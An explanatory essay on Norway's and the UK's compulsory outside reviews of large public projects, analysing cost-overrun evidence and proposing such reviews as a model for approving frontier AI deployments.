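# Compulsory outside review of major public projects in Norway and the UK as a model for approving frontier AI deployments

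## Why large projects overrun and what an outside review can change

A front-end review examines a project's case, alternatives and cost estimates before anyone decides to go ahead. Norway and the United Kingdom both require such reviews for their largest public investments, including roads, railways, defence equipment and computer systems, and both require the reviewers to be independent of the people who want the project. Norway began in 2000 and now sets the threshold at NOK 1 billion for most state projects and NOK 300 million for digital ones, according to *QA scheme*, a page from NTNU, the Norwegian university that hosts research on the system. The United Kingdom started a programme of short reviews the same year and had completed more than 1,700 by 2006, according to *Australian Government Gateway Review Process Outlined*, from the Australian trade publication Intermedium.

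The two schemes are relevant to artificial intelligence because a company that builds an advanced AI system also largely judges whether it is safe to release. Whether project reviews are a useful model for AI depends first on what they can do for projects.

### Two different failures

A project can be worth having even if it costs more than its promoters promised. Norway got a working opera house in Oslo, for example, but it cost €450 million, nearly twice the first estimate of €240 million, according to *Managing Megaprojects* (Groom and Armendariz, 2021), a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank.

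Other projects would have been poor choices even if they had kept to budget. The airport at Ciudad Real in Spain, which cost about €1 billion with its supporting infrastructure, opened in 2009 and closed in 2012, virtually unused.

Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) point out in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* that a bad estimate can cause a bad choice. Suppose a government is choosing between two roads, each with benefits worth 120. Road A's promoters estimate its cost at 80, and road B's estimate 100. The government builds A because it promises 1.5 of benefit for each unit of money, against 1.2 for B. A ends up costing 130, more than its benefits are worth, while B would have cost 100 as estimated. The overrun is easy to see, but the government also chose the wrong road. A review confined to costs can still miss a project that lacks benefits, such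 as an airport with an accurate cost estimate but no passengers.

Norway therefore has two reviews. The first, QA1, covers the choice between alternatives before the Cabinet decides. The second, QA2, covers the cost estimate and management plan before Parliament votes the money. The order matters because governments often commit to one solution very early. The promoters of Oslo's opera house held a design competition while the project's objectives were still unsettled, and once planning was well under way there was little chance of turning back.

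### Measuring an overrun

The formula is simple:

cost overrun = (final cost − estimate) / estimate

The final cost and the estimate must be at the same price level, or general inflation will look like an overrun. The word "estimate" is ambiguous, because a large project has several over the years. For example, a hypothetical railway has a final cost of 1,000 million.

| Estimate used | Amount (million) | Overrun |
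|---|---|---|
| First public estimate | 600 | 67% |
| Expected cost at the decision to build | 800 | 25% |
| Budget when the main contracts are signed | 950 | 5% |
| Ceiling at the decision to build, with a reserve for bad luck | 1,050 | −5% |

Every row describes the same railway, but the rows compare its final cost with different estimates, so a minister can truthfully say it came in under budget while an opponent complains that it cost two-thirds more than the public first heard. Similarly, later reports put Oslo's opera house under budget because they compared its final cost with the sum approved after detailed design and contracting. Measured from the first estimate, the overrun was 88 per cent.

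The best estimate to measure an overrun against depends on what one wants to know. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, use the budget at the decision to build, because they want to find out whether the people who decided had good information. Their critics Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at contracting, which usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that the contracting budget is the right baseline for judging contractors. They also concede that their own baseline has a weakness, because the real decision often comes well before the formal one, when the estimate is lower still.

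The budget at the decision to build is the natural baseline for judging front-end reviews, but a review can reduce overruns measured from it without saving any money. If reviewers persuade the government to raise the railway's budget from 800 to 1,000, the overrun disappears but the railway costs the same. The government does benefit from knowing the price before it commits itself. The same caution applies to cost ceilings. Norway uses two figures, P50 and P85, which are the costs that a project has an estimated 50 or 85 per cent chance of not exceeding. Fewer projects will overrun P85 than P50, however well or badly they are managed.

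### Three explanations

Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues sort the explanations for overruns in the literature into technical, economic, psychological and political ones (*Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, 2013). Odeck and colleagues combine the economic and political categories.

A project can overrun even when its estimate was honest, because of technical problems that no one had reason to expect. For example, tunnellers may hit weak rock that the test drilling missed and have to reinforce a stretch that the engineers expected to stand by itself.

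**Optimism bias.** Planners sincerely expect their project to go better than similar projects have gone. The promoter of the Zuiderzee Line, a proposed Dutch railway, put its cost at €4.1 billion. Analysts then compared it with 68 other rail projects and arrived at €5.7 billion, 39 per cent more, as the figure with an even chance of proving too low. The Dutch did not go ahead. (The gap alone cannot prove that the promoter believed the lower figure, but it is the kind of gap that sincere optimism produces.)

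**Deliberate underestimation** means that promoters know the likely cost but state a lower one because the true figure might stop the project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote an interview by the American planning scholar Martin Wachs with a planner who had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts because a local elected official wanted to win a federal grant. When the project cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the official told the press that he had relied on his staff and that they seemed to have made a big mistake.

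Researchers disagree sharply about how much each of these causes contributes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues hold that psychological and political bias is the root cause. They argue that planners know ground conditions can be worse than expected and clients can change their minds, but repeatedly allow too little for both. Their main evidence is that most of the errors go in one direction. Honest mistakes should produce underruns about as often as overruns, but 86 per cent of the transport projects in their data overran. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, quoted in the trade magazine TransportXtra (*Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*), reply that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main explanations, though they accept that both occur in some cases.

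That reply goes too far, given that planners have admitted to lowering their figures. Still, the direction of the errors proves less than Flyvbjerg and colleagues claim. Surprises underground raise costs more often than they lower them, and governments tend to pick the projects that look cheap. Suppose that two tunnels will each cost 100, and that honest estimators put one at 80 and the other at 120. A government that builds the cheaper-looking tunnel will record a 25 per cent overrun, even though nobody was optimistic or dishonest. The direction of an error also cannot distinguish an optimistic planner from a dishonest one. Interviews can, but only for the people who talk, and Odeck and colleagues say that decisive proofs of the wider charge of dishonesty have been "difficult to find".

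### What a reviewer could correct

An outside reviewer looks most useful for correcting optimism, because they have no attachment to the project and can compare its estimate with the final costs of finished ones. This method, which analysts used on the Zuiderzee Line, is called reference class forecasting. Analysts choose a group of comparable past projects, work out how far each ended from its estimate, and adjust the new estimate accordingly. The method needs honest records of enough similar projects, which are often hard to get, and the reviewer has to use them. Groom and Armendariz warn that optimism bias persists in highly professional organisations, even where peer review is common, so a second opinion from someone with the same training and hopes may add little.

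Outside reviewers cannot foresee technical surprises such as bad rock along a tunnel's route, but they can ask for more test drilling or for a reserve large enough to cover the usual problems. This makes the budget more realistic but does not make the tunnel cheaper.

Deliberate underestimation is harder to correct. A reviewer who can see the working papers and make a separate estimate has a decent chance of noticing that a figure is too low, but what happens next depends on who receives the finding. In Wachs's case the official wanted the low figure, so a confidential report to him would have changed nothing, though a report to the body that was paying might have. This is presumably why Groom and Armendariz recommend better forecasting methods to counter optimism, and more objective, accountable and transparent governance to counter misrepresentation.

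An outside reviewer can compare a project with the alternatives and say that nobody should build it, provided that real alternatives remain. South Korea requires an independent study of large projects before detailed planning, and only 64 per cent of the major projects assessed passed as economically and socially feasible. This shows that the reviewers were willing to reject projects. It is much harder to check whether they rejected the right ones, because nobody can observe how a rejected project would have turned out.

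### AI developers as judges of their own releases

An AI model is a computer system that has learned from large amounts of data to perform tasks such as writing, programming or answering questions. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes those within a year of the best. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether inside the company that developed it, to selected customers or to the public. Developers run safety tests before deployment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes two stages of testing, both carried out by the developer's own staff. They first assess what the model can do, for instance whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Developers may bring in outside testers at either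 stage. Many also publish safety policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of these in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include capability thresholds, the levels at which an ability would pose severe risk and call for new protections.

A developer that gains from releasing a model has a large say in judging whether it is safe to release, much as a promoter who gains from a railway estimates its cost. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest. Developers compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

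The explanations of overruns apply fairly well to AI deployments. A model may do something that no reasonable test would have revealed. A safety team may sincerely believe that its safeguards will hold even though similar ones have failed. Or a company may know of a weakness and play it down. The two kinds of failure also apply, since a company can release a useful model with poor safeguards, or release one it should not have released at all.

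AI deployments also differ substantially from public works projects. A railway's final cost eventually appears in the accounts, so anyone can compare it with the estimate. But if a model causes no disaster in its first year, its safety assessment may have been right, or everyone may have been lucky. The government can also withhold the money a roads agency needs, whereas AI companies usually spend investors' money. So even good evidence that reviews work for roads would not show which parts of them would work for high-risk AI deployments.

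Those who have proposed outside approval or auditing of frontier models have mostly looked to other industries. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme, modelled on American drug and aviation regulation, in which a firm needs a regulator's approval to market a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds the nuclear power regulator to these examples. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from food safety, consumer products, safety engineering, aviation, penetration testing (hiring experts to attack a computer system to find its weaknesses) and financial auditing. The idea of a gate, a point that a project may not pass until a review or decision has taken place, is not new to AI either. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) borrows it from NASA and DARPA, the American space and defence research agencies. But no published proposal in English for approving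 frontier models appears to build on the Norwegian or British project reviews.

Outside project review has something to add because its reviewers have an unusual role. In Norway, they scrutinise a promoter's forecast and make a recommendation, but Odeck and colleagues note that Parliament and the ministry are free not to follow it. A drug regulator, by contrast, decides for itself whether a medicine may go on sale.

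The nearest existing case is in Australia, where New South Wales adopted the British review process and now applies it to its government's digital projects. The NSW Department of Customer Service's *Digital Assurance Framework* (2024) includes AI among the risks to assess. According to Digital NSW's *What's new in the Digital Assurance Framework and AI Assessment Framework*, AI assurance applies to all government digital projects above A$5 million and to some smaller ones. Agencies must also refer any AI system with a high or critical risk to a committee of experts, whose advice, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*, does not bind them. These rules cover only the government's own projects and systems, so they give New South Wales no say over whether a developer may release a frontier model.

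## Norway's two compulsory reviews and how they work

Several large Norwegian state projects ran far over budget in the 1990s. In 1997 the government ordered a review of how it planned such investments, and a working group from several ministries examined eleven projects in transport, defence and administration. The main problems the group found were that projects grew in scope and that planning and contracts became more expensive, according to *The Norwegian state project model* (Hanssen, 2025), a presentation by a Ministry of Finance official. The group's 1999 report recommended outside review of major projects while they were still being planned, according to NTNU's *Background and history*. The report persuaded the government to act, although eleven projects are too few to establish how common overruns were across the state.

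Norway introduced QA2, the review of costs and management, in 2000. It added QA1, the review of alternatives, in 2005, because the government had come to see the choice of solution as its most important decision as a project's owner.

The current rules are in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *R-108/25 The State project model* (2025), a circular to all ministries that took effect on 21 November 2025. It divides a project into four phases: idea, concept, preliminary project and execution. QA1 comes at the end of the concept phase and QA2 normally at the end of the preliminary project. As an example, suppose a coastal agency owns some ageing ships for cleaning up oil spills.

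### QA1: choosing a solution

The ministry responsible for the agency decides whether the problem deserves a full study and, if so, writes the mandate. The study, which the circular calls a concept appraisal, has to begin with the problem rather than a solution such as buying three new ships. The agency has to describe which spills the old ships reach too late, who suffers and how the problem is likely to develop. It then sets out the needs of everyone affected, including any that conflict, and goals that someone can later verify were met. It also lists the conditions that any solution must meet.

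The agency looks for solutions only after this, and it must consider a wide range, including measures that other agencies are responsible for. The state could buy new ships, pay private shipowners to keep vessels on standby, or require tankers to take an escort through the most dangerous waters. If the agency drops an option early, it must record why.

The agency then compares doing nothing with at least two alternatives that differ in concept, such as buying ships and hiring private ones, rather than just in the number of ships bought. The comparison is a cost-benefit analysis, but it must also cover effects that cannot sensibly be priced, such as damage to a seabird colony. Doing nothing is seldom free, since the old ships would need more and more repairs and some spills would spread further. It is still the right baseline, because new ships are worth buying only if they improve on what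 would happen without them. The agency gives a P50 and a P85 for every alternative. It ranks the alternatives and may recommend waiting, for instance if better technology is on its way.

When the ministry considers the appraisal ready, it and the Ministry of Finance jointly commission QA1 from one of the consultant groups the finance ministry has under contract. According to NTNU's *A description of the quality assurance scheme*, the reviewers check that the alternatives fit the needs and make full use of the possibilities, then carry out their own uncertainty and cost-benefit analyses. They then recommend their own ranking of the alternatives, so they can, for example, advise the government to hire private vessels instead of getting the ships the agency wants.

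Commissioning the report jointly partly solves the problem Wachs's planner faced, where the only person who heard the true figures was the official who wanted lower ones. In Norway, the ministry that wants the ships commissions the report together with the Ministry of Finance, which has to find the money. The sponsoring ministry still has some influence over the result, because it writes the mandate and chooses when to send the appraisal for review. A mandate about "replacing the fleet" would bias the study towards ships from the start. The circular forbids conditions that narrow the options unnecessarily, but the reviewers and the Ministry of Finance have to notice them.

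The responsible minister must bring the case to the Cabinet within six months of the final QA1 report. The English translation of the circular has "should" here, but the Norwegian original, Finansdepartementet's *Statens prosjektmodell* (2025), has *skal*, which in an instruction of this kind means "must". The deadline does not guarantee a Cabinet decision, because the minister can recommend a solution, announce that the project will go no further, or present a plan for more work. The circular sets no penalty for lateness.

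The Ministry of Finance can comment on the proposed choice before the Cabinet meets. The Cabinet may then pick any of the alternatives or none. For projects outside transport, a ministry can also split QA1 into two stages. The Cabinet first chooses a broad option, for example between ships and private vessels, using fairly rough information. A later review then covers the detailed requirements and an updated cost estimate before planning goes further.

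### Controlling costs between the two reviews

If the Cabinet chooses new ships, a preliminary project turns the idea into drawings, a schedule and a plan for contracts. The project can grow a great deal in the time this takes. Hanssen describes rising costs in early planning as a persistent challenge. The Ministry of Finance tried to address it in 2017 with a management target and a change log.

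The management target ("target cost" in the circular's English version) is normally the P50 at the time the Cabinet chooses a solution. Suppose it is 950 million kroner for the ships. The change log records each significant change, the reason for it and who decided it. If the agency lengthens the hulls so the ships can work in heavier seas, and this raises the estimate by 150 million, the log should show what the country gets for the extra money. Without a log, the ministry might see only that the estimate had risen from 950 million to 1,100 million.

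The agency has to steer towards the target "as far as possible", but the circular accepts that some increases cannot be offset by cuts elsewhere. The ministry that commissioned the ships also judges whether a change is large enough to take back to the Cabinet. This is a weak point, because the ministry may not want to reopen a decision made in its favour. However, the circular requires the agency to update its cost-benefit analysis before QA2 and, if scope, costs or benefits have changed considerably, to reconsider whether the chosen solution is still suitable.

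The rule is looser for roads. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration sets its own management targets and can cover a cost increase on one road with savings on others in the same portfolio, usually without going back to the Cabinet. The rules for government buildings became stricter in November 2025. Building projects now need a management target, as other projects do, and a change log from the moment the Cabinet chooses a solution, according to the ministry's covering letter, Finansdepartementet's *Oppdatert rundskriv 108 Statens prosjektmodell* (2025). The ministry hopes the logs will show which mistakes recur in early estimates.

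### QA2: setting the budget and the target

By the end of the preliminary project, the agency must have a complete cost estimate and a management plan. It must also have considered at least two fundamentally different ways of contracting for the work, unless it settled that question earlier. For example, it might compare ordering all the ships from one yard at a fixed price with buying the hulls and the clean-up equipment separately.

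The estimate starts from a base cost, which covers everything the agency knows it will have to pay for, plus an allowance for items it expects but has not yet specified, such as small fittings. The base cost excludes risk, which the agency analyses separately. For example, engines may cost more or less than assumed, and there may be a one in ten chance that a shipyard goes bankrupt halfway through. Analysts give each price a range and each event a probability, then combine them into a distribution of possible total costs, usually by simulating the project thousands of times on a computer. P50 is the cost that half of the simulated projects stay within, and P85 is the cost that 85 per cent stay within.

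The agency also ranks the things it could leave out if money ran short and lists the saving from each. On the ships, the list might include a helicopter deck.

The outside reviewers then go through all of this and make their own uncertainty analysis. They also look for likely problems in how the agency plans to run the project. They recommend a budget, a target for the agency and ways to keep the project within budget. According to NTNU, a QA2 usually takes two to five months, or longer for complicated or risky projects.

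The figures for the ships might come out like this:

| Figure | Million kroner | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | 1,000 | Known and expected items, with nothing for risk |
| P50 | 1,100 | The agency target |
| P85 | 1,300 | The starting point for the budget |
| Possible cuts | 50 | Savings available if costs run high |
| Approved budget | 1,250 | P85 minus the possible cuts |

Parliament approves a budget of 1,250 million as the ceiling. The agency's task is to deliver the ships for 1,100 million. The remaining 150 million is a reserve.

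If the ships end up costing 1,200 million, the project has both an underrun and an overrun:

against the approved budget: (1,200 − 1,250) / 1,250 = −4%

against the agency target: (1,200 − 1,100) / 1,100 = 9%

The management target of 950 million is 26 per cent more than the Cabinet expected the ships to cost when it chose them. QA2 cannot reverse that earlier growth, but the change log should help explain it.

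Subtracting the possible cuts puts pressure on the agency. A budget of 1,250 million has less than an 85 per cent chance of covering the ships as designed. It has an 85 per cent chance only if the agency is willing and still able to make the cuts when costs run high, and if the cuts save as much as it estimated. Removing a helicopter deck, for example, saves very little once the yard has welded it on.

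The method is much more demanding than earlier practice. *How to succeed with Design-to-Cost*, by Peder Berg and Paul Torgersen, describes the "stone age approach" as a single estimate, often incomplete, with 10 per cent added for contingencies. (Berg is a former deputy director at the Ministry of Finance, and Torgersen is a consultant who used to run projects for the Ministry of Justice.) For the ships, that approach would give a budget of 1,100 million, which has only an even chance of being enough.

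P50 and P85 are only as reliable as the ranges and probabilities used to calculate them. If analysts are too optimistic about shipyards, their P85 may really be a P60. Checking whether the estimates are realistic takes a large group of finished projects, because even with perfect estimates, about half of all projects would cost more than their P50 and 15 per cent would cost more than their P85.

Another risk is that an agency that knows about the 150 million between the target and the budget may come to treat it as money it can spend. The ministry's instructions for the coming budget round, Finansdepartementet's *Retningslinjer for materialet til regjeringens konferanse i mars om statsbudsjettet for 2028* (2026), make this reserve harder to use. Ministries can treat the release of a small part of it as a technical adjustment, but a substantial release has to go to the Cabinet. Road, railway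 and defence projects usually share a fixed investment allocation, and the money has to come from that allocation, so more expensive ships for the navy would leave less for other defence projects.

### What the reviewers can and cannot stop

Each review must take place before a project may continue, but the project does not need the reviewers' approval. Even if the reviewers concluded that the oil-spill ships were a waste of money, the Cabinet could still choose them. After QA2, the Cabinet decides whether to put the project to Parliament, which decides whether to fund it and sets the approved budget. Neither the Cabinet nor Parliament has to adopt the reviewers' figures.

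Reviewers have no veto, but they can delay a project. According to NTNU, the review stops if an agency's documents are too thin to assess and resumes only when better ones arrive, and the ministry cannot put the investment to Parliament without a completed QA2. Reviewers can therefore insist on a proper estimate, though they cannot make the agency reduce the project's cost.

Keeping the decision with politicians makes sense for public investment. Reviewers can estimate what a tunnel to a small island will cost and how many people will use it, but whether the country should pay to keep the island inhabited is a question for politicians, whom voters can remove. The drawback is that a government can still build a poor project if it is willing to go against expert advice.

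Ministries can also begin to argue for money before the outside review is complete, using figures that nobody outside the ministry has tested. Norway's Cabinet holds its main budget conferences in March and August. Under the 2026 instructions, a ministry may base its March proposal on the agency's own study, as long as the reviewers finish in time for the ministry to update the proposal before August.

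### Which projects the rules cover

The threshold was originally NOK 500 million for all types of project covered. It rose to 750 million in 2011 and later to 1 billion, while the threshold for digital projects fell to 300 million. Part of the general increase offsets inflation. The June 2026 instructions left both figures unchanged and still referred ministries to the circular of November 2025.

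A project counts as digital here if information technology is central to it and changes how an organisation works. A new tax system would count, but a warship would not, so it falls under the higher threshold even if software makes up much of its price.

The threshold applies to the estimated budget for the whole investment, including equipment and significant one-off costs such as training, whether the money comes from taxes, loans or road tolls. QA1 applies if any alternative would exceed the threshold, and QA2 applies if the chosen one does. An agency could try to avoid review by splitting a large project into small ones, so measures that naturally belong together, or whose benefits depend on each other, must go through planning as one project.

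A ministry can ask for an exemption from QA1 if there are fewer than two different concepts to compare with doing nothing. NTNU gives the example of a pure upgrade. The ministry has to show in writing that the problem is real and that alternatives are lacking. The Ministry of Finance decides, and if the two ministries disagree, the case goes to the Cabinet. A project that skips QA1 still needs a cost-benefit analysis before QA2, and no project covered by the circular can get an exemption from QA2. In the figures that Hanssen presented, 180 of the 237 projects in QA2 had not been through QA1, so they had an outside check on their cost but not on the choice of solution. Some of these projects date from before 2005.

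Several large state bodies are exempt from all or part of the scheme. The circular does not apply to the state's direct investments in oil and gas, to the regional health authorities that build hospitals, or to Statnett, which runs the electricity grid. Projects run by Nye Veier, a state road company, and Bane NOR, the state railway company, need QA1, but once the Cabinet has chosen a solution, the companies are responsible for their own checks on costs and management, under agreements with the transport authorities. Hanssen describes the separate requirements for these bodies (other than the oil and gas investments) as similar to the main ones. But a review that a company organises of its own estimate is less independent than one whose reviewers also answer to the Ministry of Finance.

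In 2026 the question of which projects the review rules covered became a political issue. The government had planned to support a floating wind farm at Utsira Nord, off the south-west coast, with up to NOK 35 billion, many times the threshold for review. The energy minister, Terje Aasland, maintained that the rules did not apply because the wind farm was not a state investment. He argued in *Aasland*, a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, that the companies would carry the risk and would receive most of the support only once the turbines were running. He contrasted this with Langskip, where the state had paid a share of the costs as they arose.

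His distinction has some merit, since a company that pays for its own overruns has a strong reason to estimate carefully. But the circular also covers company investments that the state partly funds on non-commercial terms, so the legal position is less clear than he suggested. The fact that the companies bear risk also doesn't show whether NOK 35 billion would do more good elsewhere, which is what QA1 is meant to assess.

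On 9 June, Parliament ordered a review of support for floating offshore wind, which the opposition Conservatives had proposed (Reuters, *Norway parliament vote on subsidies review casts doubt on floating wind project*, 2026). The vote was 51 to 50 (4C Offshore, *Norwegian parliament backs review of floating offshore wind investment programme*, 2026), and the government has until the first half of 2027 to complete the work. The proposal calls for outside quality assurance and a cost-benefit analysis, and for the case to return to Parliament before the state commits to the support (Stortinget, *Innst. 401 S (2025–2026)*, a parliamentary committee's report).

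## Cost overruns in Norway before and after the reviews

The natural test of QA2 is to compare projects from before 2000 with later ones. Odeck and colleagues did this for large roads, which Norway builds often and whose costs the road agency records well. They took roads whose costs the agency had estimated between 1993 and 2012, converted the figures to 2012 prices, and kept those with a verified final cost and an estimate above NOK 500 million, the original threshold for review. This left 18 roads from before QA2 and 22 from after it.

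| | Before QA2 (18 roads) | After QA2 (22 roads) |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from the estimate | +13% | −11% |
| Median deviation | +6.5% | −11% |
| Largest overrun | +71% | +20% |
| Largest underrun | −23% | −47% |
| Share that cost more than the estimate | 72% | 27% |

In the 1990s, 13 of the 18 roads cost more than their estimates, compared with 6 of the 22 after 2000. A gap this wide between the average overruns in the two periods would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. A few roads with very large overruns raise the early average, but two tests that are less sensitive to extreme cases also show a clear difference.

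Large road projects began to come in below their cost estimates. The reason is harder to establish because Norway changed several things in these years, including how it set budgets.

### The percentile of the old estimates

Odeck and colleagues treat every estimate in their data as a P85. This is roughly right for the roads after 2000, since Parliament's ceiling is normally a little below P85. But they don't say what percentile the older estimates represented, and P85 budgets only began with QA2. If the older estimates were P50s, about half of those roads would have overrun even with perfect estimating, compared with 15 per cent of the later ones. Part of the improvement could then have come from budgeting at a higher percentile.

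Later results give a rough idea of how large that part could be. According to Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, a presentation by an NTNU professor, projects that had been through QA2 cost on average 4.4 per cent more than their P50 and 4.8 per cent less than their budget. The budget was therefore typically about 10 per cent above P50. Raising the 1990s estimates by 10 per cent would cut the average overrun from 13 per cent to about 3:

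1.13 / 1.10 ≈ 1.03

To bring it down to −11 per cent, the agency would have had to raise its old estimates by 27 per cent:

1.13 / 0.89 ≈ 1.27

So the switch from P50 to P85 might account for about 10 of the 24 percentage points. It would account for more if the old estimates were below P50, and less if they already contained a reserve.

There is some evidence that budgets in the 1990s included a reserve. Bakke, Knudssøn and Larsen's *Kvalitetssikret etter alle statens regler* (2014), an account of that year's investigation of the reviews by three journalists at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, mentions a sum for uncertainty in these budgets. This fits Berg and Torgersen's description of the older practice, in which planners added 10 per cent to a single estimate. The early group may also mix projects estimated in different ways, because Klakegg dates the road agency's first use of probability-based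 estimates to the mid-1990s.

If the old budgets did contain a reserve, most of the improvement is real in that the agency stopped underestimating costs, but the roads may have cost just as much as before.

### Other changes on Norwegian roads

Smaller roads had no outside review under QA2, and Odeck and colleagues found no improvement in their overruns. Roads under NOK 50 million overran by 11 per cent on average in both periods, and roads between NOK 50 million and 100 million by about 7 per cent. Roads above NOK 100 million went from an average overrun of 9 per cent to an average underrun of 4 per cent. Since only the larger roads improved, a general improvement in the agency's estimating is unlikely to explain the change.

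The group above NOK 100 million includes the roads large enough for QA2, and these account for much of its improvement. Taking them out leaves 29 roads in each period, whose average overrun fell from roughly 7 per cent to between 1 and 2. (This is approximate, because the study's tables don't quite agree. One of the 18 early roads overran by 71 per cent, yet the highest overrun given for the wider group is 45.)

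Odeck and colleagues interpret the improvement in these unreviewed roads as spillover. The agency estimates all its larger roads in the same way, so better habits learned under review could spread to the rest. This is plausible, but the improvement of nearly 6 points could also be what would have happened to every large road without any reviews. In that case, about 18 points of the QA2 roads' 24-point improvement would remain to be explained. If only the QA2 roads moved to P85 budgets, the new percentile may explain 10 of those 18 points, which leaves about 8 that could be due to the reviewers. With so few roads, the true figure could easily be zero or twice as high.

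The road agency was also going through reforms at the time. Odeck (2014), in *Do reforms reduce the magnitudes of cost overruns in road projects?*, studied 1,045 Norwegian road projects across three periods. The agency was a monopoly in the first period and what he calls a semi-monopoly in the second. In the third, its construction arm was a separate company that had to compete for work, and overruns and delays on larger projects fell greatly.

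The same researcher thus credits competition in one study and outside review in another for improvements that overlap in time and mostly concern larger roads. The figures for small roads can't distinguish between the two explanations. According to Odeck and colleagues, the agency puts larger roads out to tender but acquires small ones directly, so competition, like outside review, would have left small roads much as they were.

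Klakegg's account suggests a third influence, the agency's own reforms. He traces the old overruns partly to a lack of competence and adequate systems, and partly to changes of plan, which came from too little planning, local political pressure and decisions based on immature ideas. The agency responded by basing its estimates on probabilities and questioning the assumptions behind them. It used the reviews to promote these principles, so on this account the reviewers were enforcing reforms that had begun before they arrived. Odeck and colleagues also mention pressure from Norway's Auditor General, which they suggest is one reason Norwegian road overruns were already low by international standards.

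*Construction cost performance under quality-gated framework*, a study of 110 Norwegian road projects, also found smaller cost deviations after the scheme began, with a few exceptions. But it too compares earlier roads with later ones, so it has the same difficulty. A better test would compare roads just above the NOK 500 million threshold with roads just below it in the same years, since both groups would have the same agency, contractors and prices. Gathering enough roads would take a long time, because on average only about four a year qualified for QA2 after 2000.

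### Overestimation and the reviewers' own figures

Odeck and colleagues conclude that QA2 did not make the agency's estimates more accurate. Final costs went from an average of 13 per cent above the agency's estimates to an average of 11 per cent below them, and the researchers suspect that the agency inflates its estimates to avoid overruns.

This is too harsh if the figures are P85s, because a P85 is supposed to be too high for most projects. With a budget 10 per cent above P50, a road that costs exactly its P50 comes in 9 per cent under budget, which is close to the 11 per cent that they found. The more serious problem is that final costs varied far more than a 10 per cent margin can cover. This is how 27 per cent of the roads managed to exceed a figure that should have been enough for 85 per cent, even though the average road finished well below it. (Six overruns among 22 roads, where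 accurate P85s would produce three or four, could still be bad luck.)

In the same study, the outside reviewers' estimates were on average 3 per cent above the final cost, while the agency's were 11 per cent above it. The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it is suggestive at best. Odeck and colleagues had expected the agency to do better, because it had costed many more roads.

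The reviewers' figures were better than the agency's as estimates of the most likely cost, but they may well have been worse as ceilings. The study's formula treats all the estimates as P85s, and a P85 only 3 per cent above the average cost leaves little room for unexpected costs. If the roads' costs varied as much around the reviewers' figures as they did around the agency's, more than 40 per cent of the roads would have exceeded the reviewers' P85.

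Reviewers in defence have pushed the other way. FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found in *External quality assurance of defence investment projects* that outside reviewers consistently judged the uncertainty to be greater than the project teams did. A wider range of possible costs raises the P85 even if the P50 stays the same. So Norway's reviewers don't just add a safety margin to every estimate. On roads, they seem to have trimmed an estimate that was already cautious.

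How much overestimation matters is debatable. The 22 later roads had an average estimate of NOK 1,314 million and an average final cost of NOK 1,160 million. Odeck and colleagues object that the unused money could have paid for other projects sooner, but they concede in a footnote that the government would still have decided to build these roads. An estimate that is somewhat too high therefore usually does less damage than one that is too low, which can lead a government to build the wrong road. An overestimate would do real harm if it led the government to reject a good project, but a study of finished roads can't show whether that happened.

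Because overruns on smaller roads stayed at 11 per cent, Odeck and colleagues suggest that the government consider reviewing smaller projects too. But a review would take up a larger share of a small project's budget. Bakke and colleagues found that the review firms had earned over NOK 400 million from about 270 reports, or some NOK 1.5 million each. That is 0.3 per cent of the cost of a NOK 500 million road but nearly 4 per cent of a NOK 40 million one, and the review might only produce a more realistic estimate.

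### The record across all sectors

Later studies cover more projects, including railways, buildings, defence equipment and computer systems. About a quarter of the 96 projects in Welde and Klakegg's *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) went over budget. Of the 111 projects in Welde and Engebø's *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024), three out of four cost less than Parliament's budget, and the average was 5 per cent below it.

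This is a good record. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the transport projects in their international data overran, although their baseline does not include a reserve like Norway's. Welde and Klakegg conclude that better estimating and outside review together can significantly reduce overruns. Their results are consistent with that, but a high share of projects within budget doesn't show how many would have stayed within budget without the reviews.

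A quarter is also more than the method should produce. If the budgets were accurate P85s, about 15 per cent of projects, or 14 of the 96, would exceed them. If the projects' costs varied independently, chance would produce as many as 24 overruns less than 1 per cent of the time. Part of the excess probably comes from agencies that couldn't or wouldn't make the cuts that Parliament had already subtracted from the P85. The rest would mean that the P85s themselves were too low.

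The P50s also look somewhat optimistic. Klakegg reports that 41 per cent of projects finished below their P50, whereas accurate estimates would give about half. The average overrun of 4.4 per cent is less worrying than it looks, because the average cost would be above the P50 even if every estimate were accurate. A project's cost can double when things go badly but rarely halves when they go well.

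*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (Jørgensen, Welde and Halkjelsvik, 2021) is more favourable. Across 69 large Norwegian projects, it found the P50 estimates quite accurate and unbiased, and the cost ranges reasonably realistic for the group as a whole. But the ranges did not help to identify the riskier projects. A difficult tunnel should have a wider range than an ordinary office building, so that the government can hold a larger reserve for it. If the ranges don't reflect such differences in risk, the reserves may be adequate in total but too small for the tunnel.

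There is also no obvious sign that budgets became more reliable as agencies gained experience with the reviews. In the first published results, from 2013, 32 of 40 projects (80 per cent) had stayed within budget. In the larger groups of 2022 and 2024, about three-quarters had. But these totals mix old and new projects, so they could hide some improvement among the newer ones.

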